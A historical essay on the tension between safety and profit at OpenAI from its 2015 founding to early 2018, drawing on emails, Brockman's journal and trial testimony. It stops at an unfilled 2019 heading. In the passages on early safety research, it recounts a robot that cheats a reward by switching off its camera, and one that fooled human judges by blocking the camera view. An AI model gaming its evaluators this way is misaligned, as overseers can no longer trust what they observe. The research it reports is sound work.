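# Safety and profit inside OpenAI from its founding in 2015 through the GPT-3 and ChatGPT years

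## What the dispute is about and what counts as evidence

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, founded it as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015 with the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and seven others. OpenAI (2015) announced that it would advance AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that its funders had committed $1 billion. The laboratory later became a business with thousands of employees. O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press reported its value as $852 billion in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*

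Critics, many of them former employees, say that people at OpenAI who wanted to make money gained influence at the expense of those who wanted to prevent a disaster. OpenAI rejects this contrast between profit and safety. Its leaders have argued that the work needs enormous sums and that the company learns how to make products safe by releasing them.

### AGI, alignment and the case for building

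OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its April 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other people use the term differently. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, traces one definition to 1997, when the context was international security and the criteria included military operations. OpenAI's own *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". The definition matters partly because money depends on it. According to a report by The Information, relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its early corporate backer, also required AGI to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors.

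Alignment is research on making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, including the hard case where the system becomes more capable than they are. In one of OpenAI's main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers and the model is then trained towards the answers they prefer. Human judges can spot a rude reply or a wrong capital city, but they cannot reliably find a subtle flaw in a proof beyond their own skill, and the training will then reward whatever looks right to them. OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than people, and warned that such AI could lead to human extinction.

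In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He gave a reason for building it anyway in an email to Musk on 25 May of that year, which now appears in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

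The argument is that AI will arrive whatever any one group does, and that the character of whoever builds it first will affect how things turn out, so careful people should try to be first. The Charter adds that an organisation can only influence AGI's effects from the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". More recently, when announcing funding for outside researchers, OpenAI said that some alignment research depends on the most advanced models and on large amounts of computing power, which independent researchers often lack.

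Anyone who accepts those steps has a safety reason to want money, because staying at the front of the field is expensive and a laboratory that falls behind can do no good there. Musk, who had been among the most vocal in warning about AI, told his co-founders in a 2018 email that O'Brien quotes, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

Opponents reject the premise of this reasoning. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction, argues in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. The central question is whether waiting is possible. One laboratory's restraint achieves little if it merely leaves the field to less careful rivals. But if laboratories could agree to slow down, or governments could make them, then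 "someone will do it anyway" is partly self-fulfilling, since each new entrant gives the others a reason to hurry. Altman's email offers no evidence beyond his own conviction that AI development is inevitable, and much of OpenAI's later conduct rests on that assumption.

### Two meanings of "safety"

Inside OpenAI, "safety" has covered two jobs. AGI safety staff try to prevent a catastrophe from future, more capable systems, while other staff try to prevent the misuse of current products for purposes such as fraud or disinformation. OpenAI made this distinction itself in July 2023, when it said its new Superalignment team would work on controlling AI far more capable than people, "in addition to existing work" on current models like ChatGPT. McKay's *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes the same division a few months later,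 with a Safety Systems team working on present misuse and Superalignment on future models.

The two groups can have different complaints about the same period. In November 2023 The Atlantic reported that many members of the alignment team were uncomfortable with how fast OpenAI had launched GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, and thought the safety work was insufficient. The same article describes an already small trust-and-safety staff under growing strain, with people pulled off one kind of abuse to deal with another. If a company doubled its trust-and-safety staff while underfunding alignment, it would be true both that it had expanded safety work and that it had cut it.

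The boundary is not sharp, though, because misuse can also be catastrophic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a set of rules for testing models before release, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. Several of the dangers it lists involve a person using a model to do harm. On its cybersecurity scale, a "medium" model might more than halve the time a hacker needs for key tasks, while a "critical" one could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software without human help. A criminal might use either. To assess a claim about safety at OpenAI, a reader therefore needs to know which harm the speaker means and how large it is.

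### Tendencies rather than camps

In OpenAI's history, a safety-minded person is one who will give up speed, revenue or competitive position to reduce a risk. A profit-minded person gives heavy weight to revenue, growth and the value of the company's shares. These are tendencies, and the same person can have both. Altman, who had just invested in a company doing safety research, showed both in June 2015 when he told an interviewer that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He may have been joking about the end of the world. Galef (2015) records the remark in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, next to Altman's suggestion that the US president commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

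Sutskever is hard to place on either a safety side or a profit side. He co-led the Superalignment team, but he also testified, as O'Brien reports, that talk of a for-profit company began after an OpenAI system beat a top player at the video game Dota 2 in 2017, because progress in AI requires "a big computer". He wanted the computer for research, and OpenAI needed investors to pay for it.

People also disagree about whether releasing a product conflicts with being careful. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes two views. If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, today's systems are practice for that moment and developers should treat them with outsized caution. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld. If AGI arrives gradually, developers make the next system safe by learning from public use of the current one, and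 "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI now holds the second view, and calls the release of ChatGPT "a Rorschach test" because people interpreted it according to the view they already held.

An executive who presses for a launch may sincerely think it the safer course, but a launch also brings in revenue, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety is the real motive. *Planning for AGI and beyond* called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, but added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must rise. That ratio would be an excellent test if it could be measured, but OpenAI gave no unit for either quantity.

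### Five measures

Motives are hard to see, so it is better to follow things that leave a record. Five of these can be compared from one period to the next.

1. Who holds the power to decide. Somebody must be able to refuse a release, dismiss the chief executive or rewrite the company's rules. *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes a nonprofit parent that could override any for-profit interest and even cancel obligations to shareholders. A power that exists on paper counts for less than one that somebody has used successfully.

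2. Where the money comes from. A donor has no claim on profits, an investor usually expects some, and a customer can walk off to a rival's model. The terms matter as much as the amounts, above all any limit on what investors may earn.

3. Whom the company hires and who leaves. Fortune (2024), in an article on OpenAI's culture, reported that hundreds of people had joined since ChatGPT's launch, often from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier recruits came from AI research or safety. A background is only a proxy for a belief, of course. Plenty of engineers worry about extinction and plenty of safety researchers like being paid.

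4. How the company divides computing power and staff time. AI researchers need computers to run experiments, and a chip that serves ChatGPT's users is not available for alignment work. OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. That is a fixed quantity. If the company went on to use ten times as much over those four years, the promise would come to 2% of the total, even if OpenAI kept it in full.

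5. Which side wins when a launch and a safety step conflict. The Preparedness Framework made this unusually checkable: OpenAI may release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, scores "medium" or below. Most conflicts have no such rule, and the ones that end quietly in a delay seldom reach the newspapers, so the known cases probably lean towards those that safety staff lost.

The measures can change independently. In 2023 the nonprofit's board still had the authority to dismiss Altman, and used it that November, while the company was hiring hundreds of commercial staff.

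The third measure is hard to apply because no public year-by-year count of OpenAI's safety staff is widely known, though one may exist. Only a few one-off estimates circulate. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the company's scalable alignment team, which worked on supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided, at about seven people. Another often-repeated estimate is that roughly half of the AGI safety staff left in 2024. Any count also depends on who qualifies as safety staff, since a researcher who uses RLHF to make ChatGPT more polite could be included or left out.

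### Ranking the evidence

The first kind of evidence is founding documents and tax filings. They are dated, and a nonprofit's annual tax return, which American law makes public, records money actually received, whereas an announcement may record only pledges. But an organisation writes these documents about itself, for a purpose. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The founding announcement is therefore strong evidence of what OpenAI promised, but weaker evidence of what its founders privately wanted.

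The wording of OpenAI's founding announcement appears to have changed, so quotations from it need checking. On OpenAI's website it now reads that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced it on the day of the launch with the ending "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from the website a day later. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog essay attacking the plan to spread a dangerous technology widely, quotes a version without "safely" on 17 December. The edit therefore seems to date from the first week, years before the company had anything to sell.

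The next kind of evidence is emails and journals from the time, whose writers did not yet know how things would turn out. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, made many of these public. The Verge's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists emails, texts and entries from Brockman's diary. Emails can be shaped by who will read them, however. In 2015 Altman was writing to Musk, whose money he wanted and who would soon describe Google's laboratory DeepMind as "causing me extreme mental stress", so it is unsurprising that the pitch featured safety and Google. Diaries have less of this problem, but both kinds of record suffer from selection, because each side in a lawsuit publishes what helps it. Fortune (2024), covering an early stage of the case, noted that OpenAI had released only a brief selection of emails, which were damaging to Musk, and some passages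 in the public compilation are still redacted.

Sworn testimony ranks third. Unlike podcast guests, witnesses commit a crime if they lie, and the other side's lawyers can question them. But these witnesses were recalling events from as much as a decade earlier, and they had fortunes at stake. Musk owns a competing AI company, xAI, and OpenAI's executives were defending their own company. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no conclusive document and quoted the judge's view that the case depended on whom the jurors believed. The jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late, so their verdict doesn't resolve any of the disputed history.

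Reporting based on unnamed staff ranks below that, because readers cannot judge the motives of people they cannot identify. It is stronger when it draws on several sources, as The Atlantic's account of 2023 did with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. For some questions it is the best evidence available, because charters and tax returns cannot answer them. Fortune (2024), for example, relied on half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work when it reported that the team never received its promised computing power. Still, people close to a team are likely to sympathise with it, and six sources from one part of a company may all be repeating the same grievance.

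Statements by departing employees rank last as evidence, by a narrow margin. They are first-hand and usually attributed by name, but each is one person's account of a dispute that person took part in. Fortune (2025) gathered criticisms of Altman or the company from Sutskever, the former technology chief Mira Murati, and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. All four left and helped found AI companies that compete with OpenAI for staff and investors. Their criticisms may still be right, since someone who quit over safety might well start a laboratory she thought safer. Murati reportedly told colleagues in 2023, while she was still at OpenAI, that she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". If the report is accurate, that remark deserves more weight than anything she might say as a rival.

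Employees who hold equity in OpenAI gain when the company prospers, which is a reason to discount their praise. A former employee who still holds shares is more credible when she criticises the company, because she is speaking against her own interest.

Hindsight affects every later account, including OpenAI's own. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that when Microsoft first considered investing, before ChatGPT, most people there were "very skeptical" that OpenAI's claims would come true. Now that OpenAI is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, its early backers can easily seem to have been chasing an obvious fortune.

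## 2015 to 2018: a nonprofit laboratory and its written commitments

### The announcement and the billion dollars

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. It had no product to sell. OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It argued that once human-level AI came within reach, there should be a leading laboratory able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". The founders thought that having no shareholders would help OpenAI become that laboratory.

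OpenAI's founding announcement hardly mentions safety. In the text Conn reproduced that day, the only form of the word is "safely", which limits how widely AI should be distributed and which later disappeared from OpenAI's website. The closest thing to a warning is a remark about the damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly".

Three weeks earlier, Altman had described a much stricter and more concrete commitment to Musk, in emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He planned to write into the bylaws that nobody could release technology that might compromise humanity's safety without the board's consent, and to mention the rule in researchers' employment contracts. The announcement did not include this rule. Musk's reply did not address it either. He wrote that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that it was "probably better to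 have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with a charity beside it.

The first mission statement OpenAI gave the IRS, in its tax return for 2016, is closer to what people now remember. In it, OpenAI repeated the goal of advancing digital intelligence without needing a financial return, and added that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

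Musk proposed the $1 billion figure. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the company's first public reply to his lawsuit. Musk emailed them to say that they should announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and that he would cover whatever others did not provide. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the actual amounts were close to these figures, it received about one-seventh of the pledge.

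Musk gave a lower figure under oath, saying, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million", as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported. In a 2023 post on X, he had claimed $100 million. He gave the money in quarterly donations and also paid rent on an office building. In its counterclaim against him, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk himself had pledged $1 billion. The allegation overstates his part in the announcement, in which nine funders made the commitment together, but his private offer to cover the shortfall comes close to a guarantee.

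OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes a November 2017 extract from Brockman's journal recording Musk's complaint that he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions" and that people listed on the website as backers had given nothing. If Musk's figures were right, most of the other donors' $90 million came later. The laboratory, which was meant to be free of financial obligations, therefore depended heavily on Musk's goodwill for its first two years.

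### The first staff and what they gave up

OpenAI described the rest of its founding team as "world-class research engineers and scientists". None of them was known mainly for work on AI safety. People with a central interest in safety joined a little later. Dario Amodei arrived from Google in mid-2016, and Paul Christiano, who had been writing about how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves, joined in early 2017. Joshua Achiam, who worked on safety, started as an intern in September 2017 and became full-time that December, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

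Brockman put OpenAI's staff at about 40 at the start of 2017, and Sutskever counted 55 that July. In a laboratory that small, a handful of safety researchers would have been a noticeable share of the staff and known to everyone.

The offers that early staff refused have not been published, so the exact amount they gave up in pay is unknown, but they were not poor. OpenAI's tax return for 2016 lists about $1.9 million for Sutskever, who told The New York Times in 2018 that he had turned down several times as much elsewhere. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." The more important difference was that a nonprofit has no shares to give its staff, so a researcher at OpenAI in 2017 could not get rich from the success of a particular model and had no personal financial reason to want it released early.

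### The early safety research

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), the paper people cite most often from this period, had six authors, of whom only John Schulman was at OpenAI. Amodei was still at Google, as were two others, and Christiano was at Berkeley. The paper mattered because it replaced talk of distant superintelligence with five problems researchers could study on existing machines. Its running example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it vases matter (a harmful side effect), or switch off its own camera so it sees no mess (cheating on the reward). It might also need human judgment more often than people have time to give it, try something dangerous while learning (such as putting a wet mop in a socket), or behave badly in a building unlike the one where it trained.

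A year later Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which addresses the shortage of human judgment. It is hard to write a formula that scores a simulated robot's backflips, but easy for a person to recognise a backflip. The program therefore shows a person two clips of a second or two each, and the person picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to score each clip so that the odds of the person preferring one clip grow exponentially with the gap between the scores. The robot then practises against those predicted scores, producing new clips for the person to compare. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

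This work was the origin of RLHF as OpenAI came to use it. The researchers also immediately ran into the method's main weakness. In one experiment, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judge to be holding the object. OpenAI still admitted to a much larger version of this problem in 2023.

The paper is good evidence that the safety group was doing real work, and doing it with the rival the founders had set out to beat. It is weaker evidence that safety had priority over other research, because a method for teaching a machine goals that nobody can write down makes the machine more useful as well as safer.

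### Open Philanthropy's grant and its board seat

The clearest attempt to buy influence for safety at OpenAI was a grant from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with extreme risks from AI and funded chiefly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to bring more benefit than the money.

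The $30 million, spread over three years, was nearly as much as Musk gave in total, but it bought only one vote on the board. When OpenAI listed its directors in 2019, Karnofsky was one of eight, and three of the others were OpenAI executives. His independence is also debatable. Open Philanthropy disclosed when it made the grant that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano, both of whom advised it on technical matters, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He would have learned a great deal through these ties about how safety research at OpenAI was going, but they would also have made it awkward for him to conclude that it was going badly.

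### The 2017 talks on a for-profit arm

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce ideas, and that large clusters of computers "play a less important role". By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to join hundreds of chips together, so a single experiment could be 100 times larger and take about the same time, and Sutskever now attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. Before that, he explained, Google's extra machines had only let it run more experiments, not larger ones, so a university could keep up.

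In his forecast of 12 July, he said OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. Buying them would cost up to $12 million, and running them would cost $5–6 million over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he believed AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Ten billion dollars is more than seventy times what the nonprofit seems to have raised from all its donors.

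Sutskever listed four things OpenAI needed in order to build "safe AGI": the best results in the field each year, more processors, more staff, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". None of the four is about safety. One shouldn't read too much into a memo about budgets, but it does show the reasoning that OpenAI would make AGI safe by being first, which required money.

On 13 July, after a meeting, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's ambitions in AI as "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a timetable in which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit doing research and hardware in 2018, and become a government project at some unknown date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat leading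 players at one-on-one Dota 2, and that night Musk wrote, "This is the triggering event."

The founders still had to divide up the company. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that the other founders proposed equal shares, perhaps with more for anyone who put in cash. Shivon Zilis, an adviser who carried messages between Musk and the rest, counted more than 20 variations of the plan. Altman testified that an early figure Musk gave for his own share was 90% of the equity, the German broadcaster DW reported. By 4 September, Zilis told Brockman, Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" on 50 to 60%.

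Brockman testified in court that one of the August meetings began well. Musk had recently given Teslas to some of the staff, and Sutskever had painted him a picture of one in thanks. When they turned to the shares, Musk said "I decline" and walked over so fast that Brockman thought Musk was about to hit him. Musk then picked up the painting and left, saying he would withhold new funding. Brockman also testified that Musk said he deserved a majority because of his business experience, and needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. This account, reported in Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026), comes from a defendant whom Musk was suing, though its details would be strange ones to invent.

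In an email of 13 September, Musk described a board to which he would appoint four directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats elected by the ordinary shareholders. New investors would bring new directors until there were perhaps 16, when Musk's four would have a quarter of the votes. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly".

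Musk's control might not have changed quickly, because under the same proposal every new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing ones. With four of the seven seats, Musk's appointees could have refused every newcomer and kept their majority for as long as he liked. Musk said he was "super tired" when he wrote the proposal, and lawyers might have fixed this later. But Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman recalled that when Musk's co-founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children.

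On 15 September, Musk had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The founders usually called this kind of company a "b-corp". On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent an email that ended the talks.

Their main objection was that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that control, but he had also said he hated being a chief executive and then insisted on being one so that everyone would know who was in charge. OpenAI existed partly because Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would use AGI to become a dictator. They argued that it made no sense to respond by building a company in which Musk could become one. They also rejected his assurance that they could always leave, because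 once a company is on course for AGI, it matters more than any person in it.

They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much and that his reasons kept changing, and they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" But they credited him with standing firm on control when they had been ready to give it up.

Musk replied nine minutes later that they could leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but that he would give no more money until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was funding their startup for free. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In court, Musk said the others had gone back on an agreement and really wanted a for-profit in which they held as many shares as possible.

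The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Everyone in the negotiations had accepted a for-profit company, and they fell out over who would control it. The objection to Musk's control was a serious safety objection, but denying him control also left more for the people who objected, and only they could know how much that mattered to them.

### Brockman's journal

Sutskever and Brockman partly answered that question in the same email. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had driven their decisions during the negotiation. They had kept quiet about control because they thought their equity was good enough, an attitude they now called wrong.

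Brockman's private journal from that autumn, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the trial, includes the line "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" When he testified about it, his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. "It was expression of a frustration, not a plan," he said, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that he also testified that his financial interests still come second to the mission.

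The email makes the diary line hard to treat as a passing mood, although one line in a diary is thin evidence of a plan by itself. In the email, he admitted that money was influencing his decisions in September 2017 and that he thought it shouldn't. That admission counts for more than the explanation he gave under questioning nearly nine years later.

The entries about the nonprofit matter more for the lawsuit. In September 2017 Zilis had told Musk in an email that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". On 6 November, after breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote in his notes that their conclusion was "we truly want the b-corp". He also wrote that day that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the September email and the November note when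 she sent Musk's fraud claim to trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer said her ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances".

OpenAI reads the note the opposite way, as Brockman's explanation of why he would not make a promise he might break. After the September collapse, Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and signing an agreement not to solicit staff. In November they were deciding whether to accept, and on OpenAI's reading Brockman never made the promise.

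OpenAI's reading of the sentence about the lie is the better one, because the sentence is conditional and gives a reason for keeping quiet. Other lines from the same day are harder to explain away. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected Musk's story to "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him, and the word "correctly" is hard to dismiss. He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that they kept trying to work with Musk, and quotes Brockman's note that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out".

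The journal shows that by November 2017 two of the four people running the nonprofit would have preferred a b-corp under suitable control, though it does not prove that anyone lied to Musk. They ranked a well-funded nonprofit second that day, and quitting to start their own project third. Altman appears more flexible in the notes. He wanted the two of them motivated and undistracted, and if a nonprofit would not make them happy, he was prepared to "figure out the b-corp".

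### Musk leaves

Meanwhile, OpenAI was short of cash. Musk had stopped his quarterly donations, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations. Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring". It aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running report on the trial.

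The founders also considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens that might raise $10 billion. OpenAI says that Musk backed this in mid-January 2018 but had turned against it by the end of the month. He wanted OpenAI to join Tesla instead. On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that donors had some appetite for OpenAI but that investors had a "very large appetite".

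Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February. Achiam, one of some 50 or 60 people in the room, described the meeting in court testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra. Musk told the staff he had a conflict of interest because Tesla was going to speed up its AI work and would be recruiting the same engineers as OpenAI. He was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to go faster on his own. Several of the safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race. Achiam told him that racing to AGI was an "unsafe proposition", because so much about it was unknown and it would be reckless to build it before making sure it was safe. Achiam said Musk became defensive and called him a jackass.

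At the next staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass on it and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

Musk denied the incident in his testimony. Achiam is not a neutral witness, either. He is still at OpenAI, as its "chief futurist", and agreed in cross-examination that he had held equity worth more than $10 million. But the trophy exists, and it is difficult to see why his colleagues would have had it made if nothing of the kind had happened. It is also some of the best evidence about the mood among ordinary staff at the time. A junior employee had told the laboratory's most famous backer that speed was dangerous, and his colleagues thought he deserved a trophy for it. However, Musk was leaving and no longer funding the laboratory. Nobody has described an employee challenging Altman or Brockman in a similar way during those years.

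### The Charter, clause by clause

Seven weeks later OpenAI published its Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on 10 April. The Charter opens with OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which OpenAI says it would consider fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve that. Four sets of commitments follow.

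In the Charter's section on broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for the good of all and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". That phrase reflected a concern about one particular person that had arisen the previous autumn. The section also says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, manages another person's affairs and is legally obliged to put that person's interests first. OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It does not promise to remain a nonprofit, and the Charter contains neither the word "nonprofit" nor the 2015 language about financial return.

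The most unusual promise, in the long-term safety section, was that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

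The idea probably owes something to the letter Brockman had sent Musk in January. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote, and he wanted OpenAI to make it known that it would not destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". The reasoning is sound, because two careful laboratories racing each other will both cut corners, but if one drops out and lends its staff to the other, the remaining one has time to be careful.

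The promise, however, applies only to a rival that is ahead, shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety, and the Charter doesn't define either of the last two conditions. OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, at the moment when it has the most to lose by saying yes. If the leader is reckless, the promise doesn't apply, so it offers no help in the most dangerous kind of race. In 2018 the obvious candidate to be ahead was DeepMind. Seven months before the Charter, Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that they too feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. It is hard to imagine them certifying his laboratory as value-aligned and handing over their staff.

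This commitment is in tension with the claim, in the section on technical leadership, that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have any influence. A laboratory that has spent years and billions of dollars on being first will find reasons to think that it is still first, or that its competitor isn't careful enough.

The last section, on cooperation, commits OpenAI to working with other institutions and providing public goods. It also reverses part of the 2015 announcement's promise of openness. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research but now expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this. Sutskever and Musk had already agreed on sharing less in January 2016, weeks after the announcement, when Sutskever told Musk that as AGI came closer it would be "totally OK to not share the science" and Musk answered "Yup".

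### Who could enforce any of this

Almost nobody could enforce the Charter, which is a statement on a website. No other party signed it, so a rival that met every condition of the stop-and-assist promise could not have sued for the assistance. OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, which has no legal representative to enforce it. An employee could complain or resign. The board could have ordered OpenAI to comply, but it could also have decided that the conditions were not met, or rewritten the text.

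OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware in December 2015, states that the nonprofit is "not organized for the private gain of any person" and will seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if one misuses its assets, so Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* addressed its case about OpenAI's founding purpose to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. But an attorney general can police private gain far more easily than a judgment about how close a competitor is to AGI.

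The legal position of donors is uncertain. As Fortune (2025) explained, Musk's case depended on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding arrangement to use the money for a particular purpose. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called that question "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she held that Musk could try to enforce such terms even though he had given through an intermediary. He claimed the terms were that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit. He did not rely on OpenAI's promise to stop competing, and could hardly have done so, because he had suspended his quarterly donations months before OpenAI wrote it down.

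In November 2015, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring board consent for dangerous releases, with a reference to it in every researcher's contract. That rule would have had real force, because a director could have invoked it and an employee could have pointed to it. The Charter contains no rule this specific.

### Was the founding period safety-first?

People who think OpenAI later went wrong tend to judge it against these years, with some justification. Its safety researchers were doing original work, a funder worried about catastrophe had a seat on the board, and staff could not profit from a hasty release.

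The nonprofit form is the weakest part of the case. Musk questioned it before the launch, and all the leaders had agreed to replace it within about 20 months. In January 2018 Brockman's advice was to "try our best to remain a non-profit", which suggests he expected to lose that status. He gave this advice under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". Musk had used the same phrase in September 2017, when he told the others that in moving to a for-profit they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Both men may have been sincere about the mission, but they also saw the nonprofit's good name as an asset in recruiting and fundraising.

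Someone who accepted the founders' case for getting to AGI before Google could still doubt the nonprofit and want a for-profit for safety's sake. Musk himself was content with a for-profit that he controlled. He told the court that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humans before future digital life, Fortune (2026) reported. Asked at the trial whether running an AI company for profit is a safety risk, he said it creates "some safety risk" and agreed that his own company, xAI, has it.

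A better test is whether anyone gave up speed, revenue or position to reduce a risk. OpenAI had no revenue to give up. The published emails from 2015 to early 2018 are full of urgency about DeepMind, and they seem to contain no case in which the founders slowed a project because it was dangerous, though a program that plays Dota 2 and a robot hand learning to turn a Rubik's cube were not very dangerous. The leaders did give up something when they refused Musk's terms, since he was their largest donor and they had nobody ready to replace him. They defended that decision at the time on safety grounds, but it also kept them in control of OpenAI.

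## 2019: the capped-profit company and Microsoft's first billion

### GPT-2 and the staged release

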